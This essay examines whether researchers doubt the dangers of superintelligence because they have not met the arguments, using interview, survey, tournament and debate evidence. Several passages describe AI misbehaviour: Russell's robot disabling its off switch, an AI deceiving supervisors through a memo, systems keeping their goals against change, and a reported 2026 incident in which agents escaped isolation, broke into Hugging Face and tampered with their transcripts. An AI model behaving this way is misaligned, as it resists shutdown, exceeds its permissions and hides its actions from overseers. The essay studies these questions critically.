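Thirty researchers who had never heard of AI alignment still called the alignment argument valid. Based on the published totals, about 53% of the people who didn't know the term accepted the argument at some point, compared with about 63% of those who knew it. In a sample this small, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Field also found a weak link between familiarity and concern, but a handful of safety researchers could have produced the link he found. Only two of Gates's interviewees gave long-term AI safety as their field, so specialists can't account for much of the gap in Gates's interviews.

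If ignorance had been the main obstacle, we would expect roughly what we see, a small gap between newcomers and people who already knew the argument, because everyone had just heard it. But we would also expect a large majority of both groups to accept it, and 40 of the 95 who responded never called the alignment argument valid. Among 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both. Explanation may have won over some doubters, but many researchers heard a patient account of the case and still rejected part of it.

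Computer-vision researchers fit the unfamiliarity explanation best. They were the least likely to have heard of AI safety, most never accepted the alignment argument, and they were more likely than other interviewees to say that the conversation had changed their minds. But there were only 14 of them, and Gates's team compared so many groups and answers that some patterns would appear by chance. Chance could also explain why researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities.

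### Objections that meet the argument, and objections that miss it

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument commonly gave one of these reasons:

- developers will solve such problems in the normal course of building AI;
- humans also fail to do exactly what others want, so the danger is no worse than the one we already live with;
- developers will test systems and catch faults before releasing them;
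- nobody will give an AI an objective that causes this trouble;
- an AI can be safe without being perfectly aligned.

The two most common objections to the argument about shutdown were that developers would not design the AI's objective in this way and that humans or other AIs would supervise the AI.

Several of these objections contradict a premise that the argument actually uses. Someone who expects testing to reveal the faults disputes Bostrom's claim that a dangerous system would hide them. Someone who makes the comparison with humans accepts that the problem exists but questions how bad it would be. They still need a reason to think that an AI far more capable than any person would do no more damage than a person.

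The appeal to supervision is weaker, because Gates's story already includes supervisors, and the AI deceives them by leaving facts out of a memo. A researcher would have to explain why the supervisors would discover the deception. Some of Gates's interviewees may have had an explanation in mind, and in a conversation one can ask for it.

*Interview with cvgig*, the transcript of a March 2022 conversation with an anonymous computational neuroscientist, shows that a researcher can understand an idea without knowing its name. On the alignment problem, the researcher said, "Oh, I completely agree", and added that neither a company nor a society could ever settle on what the AI's objective should be. Asked about AI alignment by name shortly afterwards, the researcher said, "No, I don't know what that is." A survey like Field's, which asks about terms, would have counted this researcher as ignorant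 of an idea they had just explained well.

The argument about shutdown went less well. The researcher thought it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell a robot chief executive to maximise profit and not people's happiness. That is an objection to Gates's example, but the argument also holds for a machine that maximises happiness. It can't do that once it is off, so it has the same reason to avoid being switched off. The researcher went on to say that simple objectives have "pathological consequences" in large systems, which supports the argument.

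The same researcher raised a much better objection about whether AI would keep improving. Gates had suggested that more money, talent and computing power might carry present methods to general AI. The researcher replied that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", meaning that growth that is about to level off can look just like growth that will continue. This objection directly challenges the inference from past growth to future growth, and reading more about instrumental convergence would not resolve it.

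One researcher thought general AI was more than fifty years off and described the dangers as "something to get to eventually". Someone who accepts the alignment argument but expects to have decades to deal with it could seem sceptical in a poll about priorities and worried in a poll about the argument.

Some interviewees could state the case without help. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates spoke to a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto who had read several writers on AI safety. Before Gates had set out either argument, Duvenaud offered an analogy in which "primates built something that was very slightly smarter than them", and monkeys no longer have any say in their future. But his main concern was that AI would help governments and other institutions control and mislead people, and he wondered why people in AI safety didn't talk more about that. So even researchers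 who know the literature and are worried don't always worry about the same thing.

### What the interviews changed

Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share among all 97 would be 25%.

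In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

Gates asked for a yes or a no, so the 51% who answered yes didn't say which belief had changed or in which direction. Some may have left the interview with a better argument against the danger, so the figure isn't necessarily the share who were persuaded of it. Of the 19 people who said during the interview that they hadn't changed their minds, seven later reported a lasting effect. They may have changed their minds afterwards, or counted having a new subject to think about.

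About 60% of researchers who had never accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had accepted it, although this difference could be due to chance. Gates's team took it as a sign that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting. The doubters may also have had more room to change their views.

The 12 people who did something new are stronger evidence that exposure matters, because almost all of them had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. But none of them had told Gates they were interested in working on it, and a "new action" might be as small as reading an article or raising the subject with a colleague.

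Gates had no comparison group, such as similar researchers who had an equally friendly hour-long conversation about AI and privacy and were asked months later whether it had affected their beliefs. AI also advanced between the interviews and the follow-up. For example, OpenAI unveiled its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Researchers may have credited the interview with a change that the news had caused, and only controlled studies can separate these influences.

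All of these findings date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gates's standard example of an impressive system was GPT-3, and some interviewees didn't know what even that generation of AI could do. The share of researchers who have heard of AI alignment has probably risen since. In Field's later survey, two-thirds of respondents said they knew at least a little about the alignment problem, although he asked a different sample a different question. The 2025 interviews about automating AI research are more recent but covered only 25 people.

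### Manners and persuasion

People are polite to someone who takes an interest in their work, and politeness can look like agreement. In the conversation with the neuroscientist, Gates answered the doubts about present methods by pointing to the unexpected successes of DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked whether those companies might keep surprising people. The researcher said, "Yeah, I think it's possible," and a little later told Gates, "you're totally right" about how impressive the examples were. At the end the researcher reported having changed their mind about nothing in particular, though someone who read only the middle of the transcript might have thought Gates had persuaded them.

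Gates was aware of the problem. When the neuroscientist called it a good interview, Gates replied, "People tell me they have a good time and I'm like, are you lying?" The neuroscientist said it was nice to talk about long-term effects that don't come up from day to day. Many people would presumably say the same about a conversation that had not persuaded them.

Gates was also arguing for one side. When the neuroscientist said that an AI should serve human happiness and not profit, Gates called this "ahead of the game". Gates mentioned being part of the AI alignment community only when the researcher asked what the interview was for. An attentive listener could have guessed this earlier, since Gates had answered several doubts about the case for danger and raised none.

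In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), which introduced the first eleven transcripts, Gates described the interviews as a chance to lay out reasons for concern and gave advice to others who wanted to reach researchers. Gates compared the work to therapy and suggested that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open the researcher is, regardless of how strong the arguments are. This is good advice for advocates, but it makes the interviews harder to use as evidence of what researchers think, because some of their agreement may be a response to Gates's friendliness. An equally friendly and well-informed sceptic might have drawn concessions in the opposite direction from the same researchers.

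The conversations still have some value as evidence, because Gates came closer than any survey did to Beckstead's test of actually trying to persuade people. Continued disagreement is also more informative when an advocate is present, since someone who rejects an argument in front of a friendly, well-prepared defender has at least heard it and is probably not rejecting it to be polite.

### How many researchers know the case?

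When Gates published the first transcripts, a reader who had talked to AI researchers commented that many of them knew the arguments well and had often read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The reader thought people in AI safety were wrong to assume that researchers hadn't considered the matter. Gates replied that most people in the larger sample had not thought much about the world in fifty years or heard of AI alignment, and that their objections were generally less thought through than those of people Gates had picked individually.

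Both may have described their own experience accurately. Gates picked five of the first eleven interviewees because their opinions on safety seemed particularly useful, and these five had thought about alignment an unusual amount. Someone whose acquaintances resemble those five will meet many well-read sceptics and conclude that doubters know the arguments, while someone who talks mostly to authors drawn from a conference list will meet people who are hearing the arguments for the first time. It may also be easier to find well-read sceptics than to estimate how common they are, because people with something to say about AI risk are more willing to discuss it repeatedly. For example, the computer scientist Michael Littman answered Kruel's emailed questions, and Gates interviewed him a decade later.

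## Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

If experts doubt the dangers of superintelligence mainly because they haven't met the arguments, a fair hearing should persuade many of them, and people who know the arguments well should mostly agree with one another. Field's respondents barely changed their views after reading for five minutes. About half of the researchers who answered Gates's follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but they didn't say in which direction. Other researchers have measured opinion before and after an hour-long public event, a four-month forecasting tournament, and eight weeks of paid discussion between opponents.

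### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

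In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. The table groups those 89 by how much they said they had known about the arguments beforehand, leaving out one person who had known nothing.

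| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The unfamiliarity explanation predicts this pattern, since the people who knew the arguments least changed their estimates the most. But another result in the same data fits it badly. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who knew little about them, though they should have been if learning the arguments makes people worry. By the end of the evening, greater familiarity was associated with lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25).

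This may be because the effect of a persuasive talk wears off, or because people who study the subject for longer also come across the replies. The most likely explanation is that the book's title attracted worried people, whether or not they had read anything. The average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. An audience like this contains few sceptics, so we can't tell from it whether hearing the arguments changes sceptics' minds.

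Even for this audience, we can't be sure that the arguments caused the change. Kestin and Soares had no control group. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may lean towards his view when they answer, even anonymously. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have liked the event less than those who answered both. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge several of these weaknesses.

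The order of the questions may have exaggerated the difference between newcomers and the rest. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone surprised by the talk might have realised how little they had known and ticked "a little", while someone with the same background who heard nothing striking might have ticked "a moderate amount". The people whose views changed most would then tend to count as newcomers because their views had changed.

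The ten self-described experts are too few to support any conclusion, since only two of them changed their answer. They had also rated how well they knew the arguments, and a person can know them well without being an AI researcher. Only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers of any kind. The survey shows that an hour with an advocate can lead interested members of the public to raise their estimates of the danger, at least in the short term.

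### Four months in a tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave sceptics much longer to reconsider. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

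Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easy when nobody will score the forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

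Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given the arguments a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had hardly met the case for extinction before, including AI specialists, some of whom might just "make robot arms". He doubted that even a smart person could absorb it in a couple of months of discussion shared with a dozen other questions.

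The advocates may not have been ready to argue their case either. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI advances were hype. He was unprepared to explain to them why he disagreed. So the tournament doesn't show whether the superforecasters rejected the case or never heard it put well.

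### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024 and in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. They describe the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, most of them found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

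The sceptics in this study had far more exposure to the arguments than in any other study. They first read a long series of Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and other material that Open Philanthropy recommended. Most attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Between calls, they argued in an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

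Each participant estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, and almost all of the movement came from the concerned side. If the sceptics had doubted the dangers because they didn't know the arguments, most of the movement should have come from them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. The sceptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

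Few of the concerned participants changed their forecasts because a sceptic persuaded them. Six lowered their forecasts, and three of them said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, just before the project began. One participant cut a forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because many leading figures in AI had publicly warned of the risk of extinction, which made it more likely that someone would slow the research.

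A few sceptics did respond to the arguments. One came to see instrumental convergence as more dangerous after discussing it with another participant, but later cut their overall forecast from 3% to 2% because they expected regulation to slow AI down. Another nearly tripled their forecast, though only from 0.4% to 1.1%, after considering that an AI might have no connection with humans and that there could be a dangerous period when it was gaining control but not yet clearly superior.

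Eleven people are enough to rule out a large effect but not a moderate one. In the made-up figures used earlier to illustrate the unfamiliarity explanation, rejection fell from 80% to 30% after proper examination, so about five in eight doubters changed sides. If that were true of people like these, the chance that none of the eleven would change sides would be about 1 in 50,000. If only one in four would change sides, the chance would be about 4%.

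Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had already taken part in a four-month tournament without changing their minds. This would have excluded the most persuadable people, but it can't have excluded many, because so few people changed their minds in the tournament.

### Did the sceptics understand the arguments?

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the case for danger as the concerned group put it with the same case as the sceptics put it. The sceptics' answers covered:

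- fast progress in AI;
- the difficulty of alignment;
- instrumental convergence;
- the commercial pressure on developers to be careless;
- the weakness of historical averages as a guide to something unprecedented.

The concerned participants had given all five. They summarised the sceptics' case about as well.

The researchers judged the match by reading the two sets of answers side by side. This is a looser check than an ideological Turing test, and some details suggest that a stricter test would have caught misunderstandings. In the final survey, one sceptic, called Flint in the study, was still writing about "super-sentient" AI. Another, Gus, had described the risk of extinction as a risk from sentience, although he added that one might just call it independent agency. Instrumental convergence requires neither sentience nor hostility. Perhaps these sceptics were using words loosely, or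 perhaps they still partly pictured the danger as films do, even after eight weeks of instruction.

The sceptics' summaries also omitted an argument that some concerned participants thought basic. The sceptics reasoned that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong, so its probability must be small. Several concerned participants argued the reverse, that *survival* requires a long series of things to go right. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these two habits "default-success" and "default-failure". Instead of the default-failure argument, the sceptics more often credited the other side with arguing that we should prepare for the worst even if it is unlikely.

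Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some on each side still felt misunderstood by the other. The evidence against lack of engagement is stronger, because 80 hours is more time than most AI researchers will ever spend on the question.

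Gus, for example, knew the arguments about instrumental convergence but rejected the style of reasoning behind them. He wrote that he had followed the arguments, but had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with great suspicion. More reading about instrumental convergence is unlikely to persuade someone who objects to thought experiments in general.

### What they still disagreed about

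The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
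| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| AI causes at least one of them in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The "very bad outcomes" include extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a steep fall in human wellbeing. The sceptics considered such outcomes within a thousand years almost as likely as the concerned group did. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The 0.12% figure alone would wrongly suggest that they dismissed the danger.

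The definition of existential catastrophe also makes the sceptics look more dismissive than they were. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live permanently under machine control would not count, although it is one of the outcomes worried people fear most. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind, and found the focus on extinction confusing.

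Much of the remaining disagreement was about the speed of change. The sceptics disputed the premise of a rapid takeoff. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that AI would be unable to do, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots would lag behind software, and that people and companies would adopt new AI more slowly than enthusiasts expect. The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would soon speed up AI research, and that a system without a robot body could act through computers or by paying, persuading or blackmailing people.

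The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

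New evidence could in principle settle some of this. Participants suggested about 250 events that might change their minds by 2030. In one of the most useful, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group finds that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Two sceptics said this would raise their forecasts to 5%, one from 0.02% and the other from 0.5%. Most would have changed theirs much less, and the median sceptic's forecast would have risen from 0.1% to only 0.25%.

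Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics would respond to real demonstrations but not to theory. On these figures, a demonstration wouldn't persuade most of them either, though people may misjudge how they would react to an event that hasn't happened. Someone could check by asking the same eleven what they think of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

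Each group was swayed by other people's opinions only if they came from its own side. For the sceptics, the most informative event on the list was superforecasters becoming more worried about AI. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from hearing that alignment researchers had changed their minds, which was the second most informative event for the concerned group. Each group was willing to treat its own experts' opinions as a proxy for evidence it hadn't seen, but thought the other side's experts reasoned too badly for their opinions to count.

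### Do people who know the arguments agree?

Disagreement among the concerned participants counts against the unfamiliarity explanation as much as disagreement between the groups does. Their final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the lowest was closer to the highest forecast among the sceptics, 2%, than to any other in the concerned group. Ignorance of the arguments can't account for these differences, because Open Philanthropy's staff and others had recommended the concerned participants as people who could explain the case well.

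They also disagreed about what particular events would mean. Six of the eleven thought explosive economic growth would be a reason to worry less, and five thought it would be a reason to worry more. Stella, one of the six, reasoned that people must be able to control AI if they can get that much work out of it. Vincent thought AI that could produce such growth would have a lot in common with AI that could destroy the world. Both knew the arguments about goals and shutdown, but neither argument covers how to interpret economic growth.

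Everyone in the concerned group knew the arguments and regarded the danger as serious, but the researchers had chosen them because they expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that knowing the arguments produces agreement. To test that, researchers would have to choose well-informed people without first asking what they thought.

### How far this applies to academics

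Nine of the study's eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people who are good at predicting elections and wars, so the results may not apply to sceptical professors of computer science.

Superforecasters may be harder to persuade with this kind of argument than other people. They earned their records on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, where "things will mostly stay the same" is a very good starting assumption. An argument that this time is different conflicts with the habit that made them successful. Most academics have no such record to protect, and mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists work with long chains of reasoning every day. Many of the academics Gates interviewed accepted the arguments about alignment and shutdown within a single conversation.

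There are also reasons to think academics might be less open to persuasion than superforecasters. A superforecaster who isn't a specialist has to take some technical claims on trust. One sceptic, Blake, admitted to working "completely outside of my area of expertise" on a question about the price of computing power. A machine-learning researcher could check such claims and might find mistakes in them. Researchers also have a professional stake in the subject and, unlike the superforecasters, weren't paid to listen to the arguments.

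Rosenberg and colleagues wanted strong disagreement, so they chose people with estimates of around 0.1% and 25%. This left out people with estimates in between, yet about half of the researchers in the December 2024 survey fell between 1% and 25%. Someone at 3% who has barely thought about the subject may be easier to persuade than someone who has defended 0.1% in a tournament. The study does show that informed and attentive people can remain sceptical after a long and fair hearing, but not how many sceptical academics are like them.

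### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

The most famous experts to have changed their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 both signed a statement, which Kestin and Soares quote, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People often cite them as proof that sceptics change their minds once they examine the arguments.

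Hinton had known the central argument for years. In 2015, he accepted the danger in principle but considered it remote. A *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom that year described the two men talking at a meeting of the Royal Society in London. Hinton told the magazine that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He also remarked that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, which is the premise of the loss-of-control argument.

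When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He gave *MIT Technology Review* two reasons. Large language models contained far more knowledge than any one person has, despite having many fewer connections than a human brain, so their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Many copies of a model could also share at once whatever any one of them had learned.

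This argument was partly new, since people had been able to copy software for decades before Hinton drew this conclusion from it. But he worked it out himself while thinking about what the latest systems could do, rather than getting it from the literature on AI risk.

Bengio's account is similar. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that recent progress had led him and other leading researchers to revise their estimates of when human-level AI might arrive, from decades or centuries to a few years or a couple of decades. He too had come across the worries earlier. In 2017 he attended a conference at Asilomar in California on making AI beneficial and signed the resulting principles, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

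New evidence of what AI could do seems to have mattered more to both men than new arguments about danger. They had been among the people who accept much of the reasoning but think the danger is far away, and the language models removed their reason for thinking so. They knew the case for danger and were not firmly opposed to it, so neither explanation of expert doubt describes them well.

But the evidence wouldn't have alarmed them without the argument. An impressive chatbot gives someone a reason to fear extinction only if they already think people might fail to control something cleverer than themselves. LeCun saw the same systems and remained unworried. If many other researchers doubt the danger because they think it is far off, progress in AI will change more minds than explaining instrumental convergence again.

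Two eminent converts don't show how common such changes of mind are, because a pioneer who announces that he now fears his own invention is more likely to make the news than one who reconsiders and stays calm. People are also unreliable judges of what changed their minds, although Hinton's remarks from 2015 are on record and don't depend on his memory.

Their change of mind then influenced others. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration raised a forecast of 0.1%, citing, among other reasons, a better sense of how Hinton and other developers saw the risk. This was reasonable, since Hinton knows a great deal about neural networks. But if a minister hears from Hinton and from ten people who changed their minds because of him, those eleven opinions are not independent.

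### Does a change of mind show that the argument is sound?

A good speaker can persuade people of something false. Kestin could have tested for this by sending half the Harvard audience to hear an equally able sceptic in another room. If the newcomers in that room had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the rise among the others would mainly show that newcomers follow the first good speaker they hear. If the sceptic had hardly moved them, Soares's success would be some evidence that he had the better arguments. Kestin didn't run this comparison, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

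The newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than in any other group. An hour spent on a difficult subject is a poor reason to become that much more confident, whichever way the estimates moved.

The arguments people hear have usually been refined through practice. Advocates who talk to hundreds of researchers learn which examples persuade people and drop the ones that don't, and they would do this whether or not their conclusion was true. Sceptics who give talks and interviews learn the same way.

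A failure to persuade also doesn't show that an argument is unsound, because the listeners may be wrong. The tournament provides a partial check, since some of its short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The specialists underestimated AI too, but the superforecasters would have forecast the speed of progress more accurately if they had moved towards the specialists' view in 2022.

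The results don't show which group was right about the danger. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who forecast well were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than those who forecast badly.

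## Objections from critics who know the arguments

If sceptics doubt the dangers of superintelligence because they don't know the arguments, we would expect most of them to object to claims that nobody defends. We can test a published objection by assuming it is entirely true and checking whether the argument still holds. If it does, the critic has missed the argument. If a step fails, the critic has found something the argument needs, and we can then ask whether the objection is true.

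### An objection that misses

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

Even if these critics are right that no machine will ever want to dominate anyone, this does not refute instrumental convergence, because Bostrom and Russell derive it from the pursuit of ordinary goals and do not claim that intelligence creates a drive to dominate.

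LeCun then posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers challenged him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. One reader complained that LeCun had never addressed the claim that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Russell explained the claim with an example, and Bengio asked LeCun for his response.

LeCun restated the argument that a robot can't fetch you coffee if it is dead, so it will develop self-preservation as a subgoal and might even kill you if you get in the way. He said he understood this perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

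LeCun's better-known remark about survival instincts didn't show whether he was unaware of the argument or unconvinced by it, but the thread shows that he was unconvinced. Someone who had read only the *Scientific American* article would have wrongly counted him among the critics who don't know the argument. Researchers who write for the public often attack the danger as films portray it because that version is the one their readers know, so counting objections in newspapers and magazines would exaggerate how many critics don't know the real argument.

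### The robot and the off switch

Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a nearby human will switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

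LeCun and Zador mostly accepted the mathematics and rejected the set-up. A small extension of Russell's example shows where their objections apply. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let

- p be the chance that the human switches it off before it delivers the coffee;
- q be the chance that it fails anyway if it attacks, for instance because other people retaliate;
- c be a penalty for attacking, which the designers have built into its objective.

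The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 − q − c if it attacks. So it attacks if p is greater than q + c.

Russell's example sets q and c to zero, so even the smallest risk of being switched off is enough. Zador thought q would be large, since humans would fight back or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun thought c would be large, because any competent designer would include such a penalty. He compared a superintelligent machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one.

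These are good objections to the example, and each has a reply. Retaliation deters a robot only while people can defeat it, so q shrinks as machines become more capable. The penalty c covers only the acts designers have thought of. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. The robot would then incur no penalty for violence, and nobody could correct it. Russell answered that this was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid.

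LeCun also argued that people can change a machine's objective when it misbehaves. He gave the example of Facebook, where he worked, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this example proved his own point, since a large company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, saying that early jetliners had lost their wings and engineers had fixed the problem.

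He assumes in his reply that the machine will let people change its objective. Bostrom had argued in 2012 that a capable system has a reason to keep its present goal, because a system with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. LeCun's list of safeguards doesn't address this. Towards the end of the thread he wrote that perhaps the real disagreement was over the risk of building powerful systems with badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives. The word "somehow" suggests that he hadn't absorbed this part of the argument, though he could restate the part about survival. People can be familiar with one part of instrumental convergence but not another, and a survey question about whether they know the term wouldn't detect this.

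LeCun proposed, as a last resort, a second machine built only to neutralise the first. He claimed that it would win every time if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio replied that when engineers train one network to judge another, the judge tends to be biased, and that much more research was needed.

Bengio also suggested that the two sides might differ over how much risk to accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can solve the alignment problem, and Russell was not. If so, explaining instrumental convergence further could not have settled the disagreement. At the time, Bengio thought people might well solve the problem. About four years after hearing the whole argument from its best-known defender, he became one of its most prominent advocates.

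### What the agents of 2026 add

LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without reference to the objective they had used in training. He thought that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, debating how to control one was like arguing about the sex of angels.

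That was reasonable in 2019, but companies now sell agents that plan and act over many hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. This counts against LeCun's claim that simple terms in an objective will easily prevent such behaviour, because OpenAI is a competent developer and had strong reasons to include them.

It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence in general. The agents were working on security tests, which involve breaking into computers, so they may have carried an assigned task too far rather than sought power that would help with any goal. But they also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which is closer to what Bostrom predicted, because hiding things from overseers is useful for a very wide range of goals.

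LeCun could answer that people discovered the break-in and can now repair the fault, as they did with the jetliners. That answer is sound as long as people can recover from the mistakes. The incident challenges the claim that AI has no tendency to exceed its limits, but not the claim that people will catch such behaviour in time.

### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson, the economist who had asked AI researchers about progress in their subfields, objects to a different part of the case. He and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, where both wrote, and the exchange came out as a book in 2013. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) still cites the book on the dispute over self-improvement.

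Yudkowsky thought that one project, perhaps a small one, could produce an AI that improved itself until it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson agreed that machines would one day do nearly all work, and that growth could speed up enormously. The world economy began to double much faster when people took up farming, and faster again when they built factories. He thought another such jump might cut the doubling time to weeks or months, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

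His main reason was that a capable mind needs many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Different teams discover these one at a time, and rivals copy them, buy them or find them independently. Firms and cities also reinvest what they gain, yet none has grown so fast that it left everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky answered by pointing to human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same design, but fairly modest changes put humans in charge of the planet, and our ancestors didn't share those changes with chimpanzees. An AI that found a comparable improvement could likewise keep it to itself. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because they could learn from one another, which favours large networks of minds over a single brilliant one.

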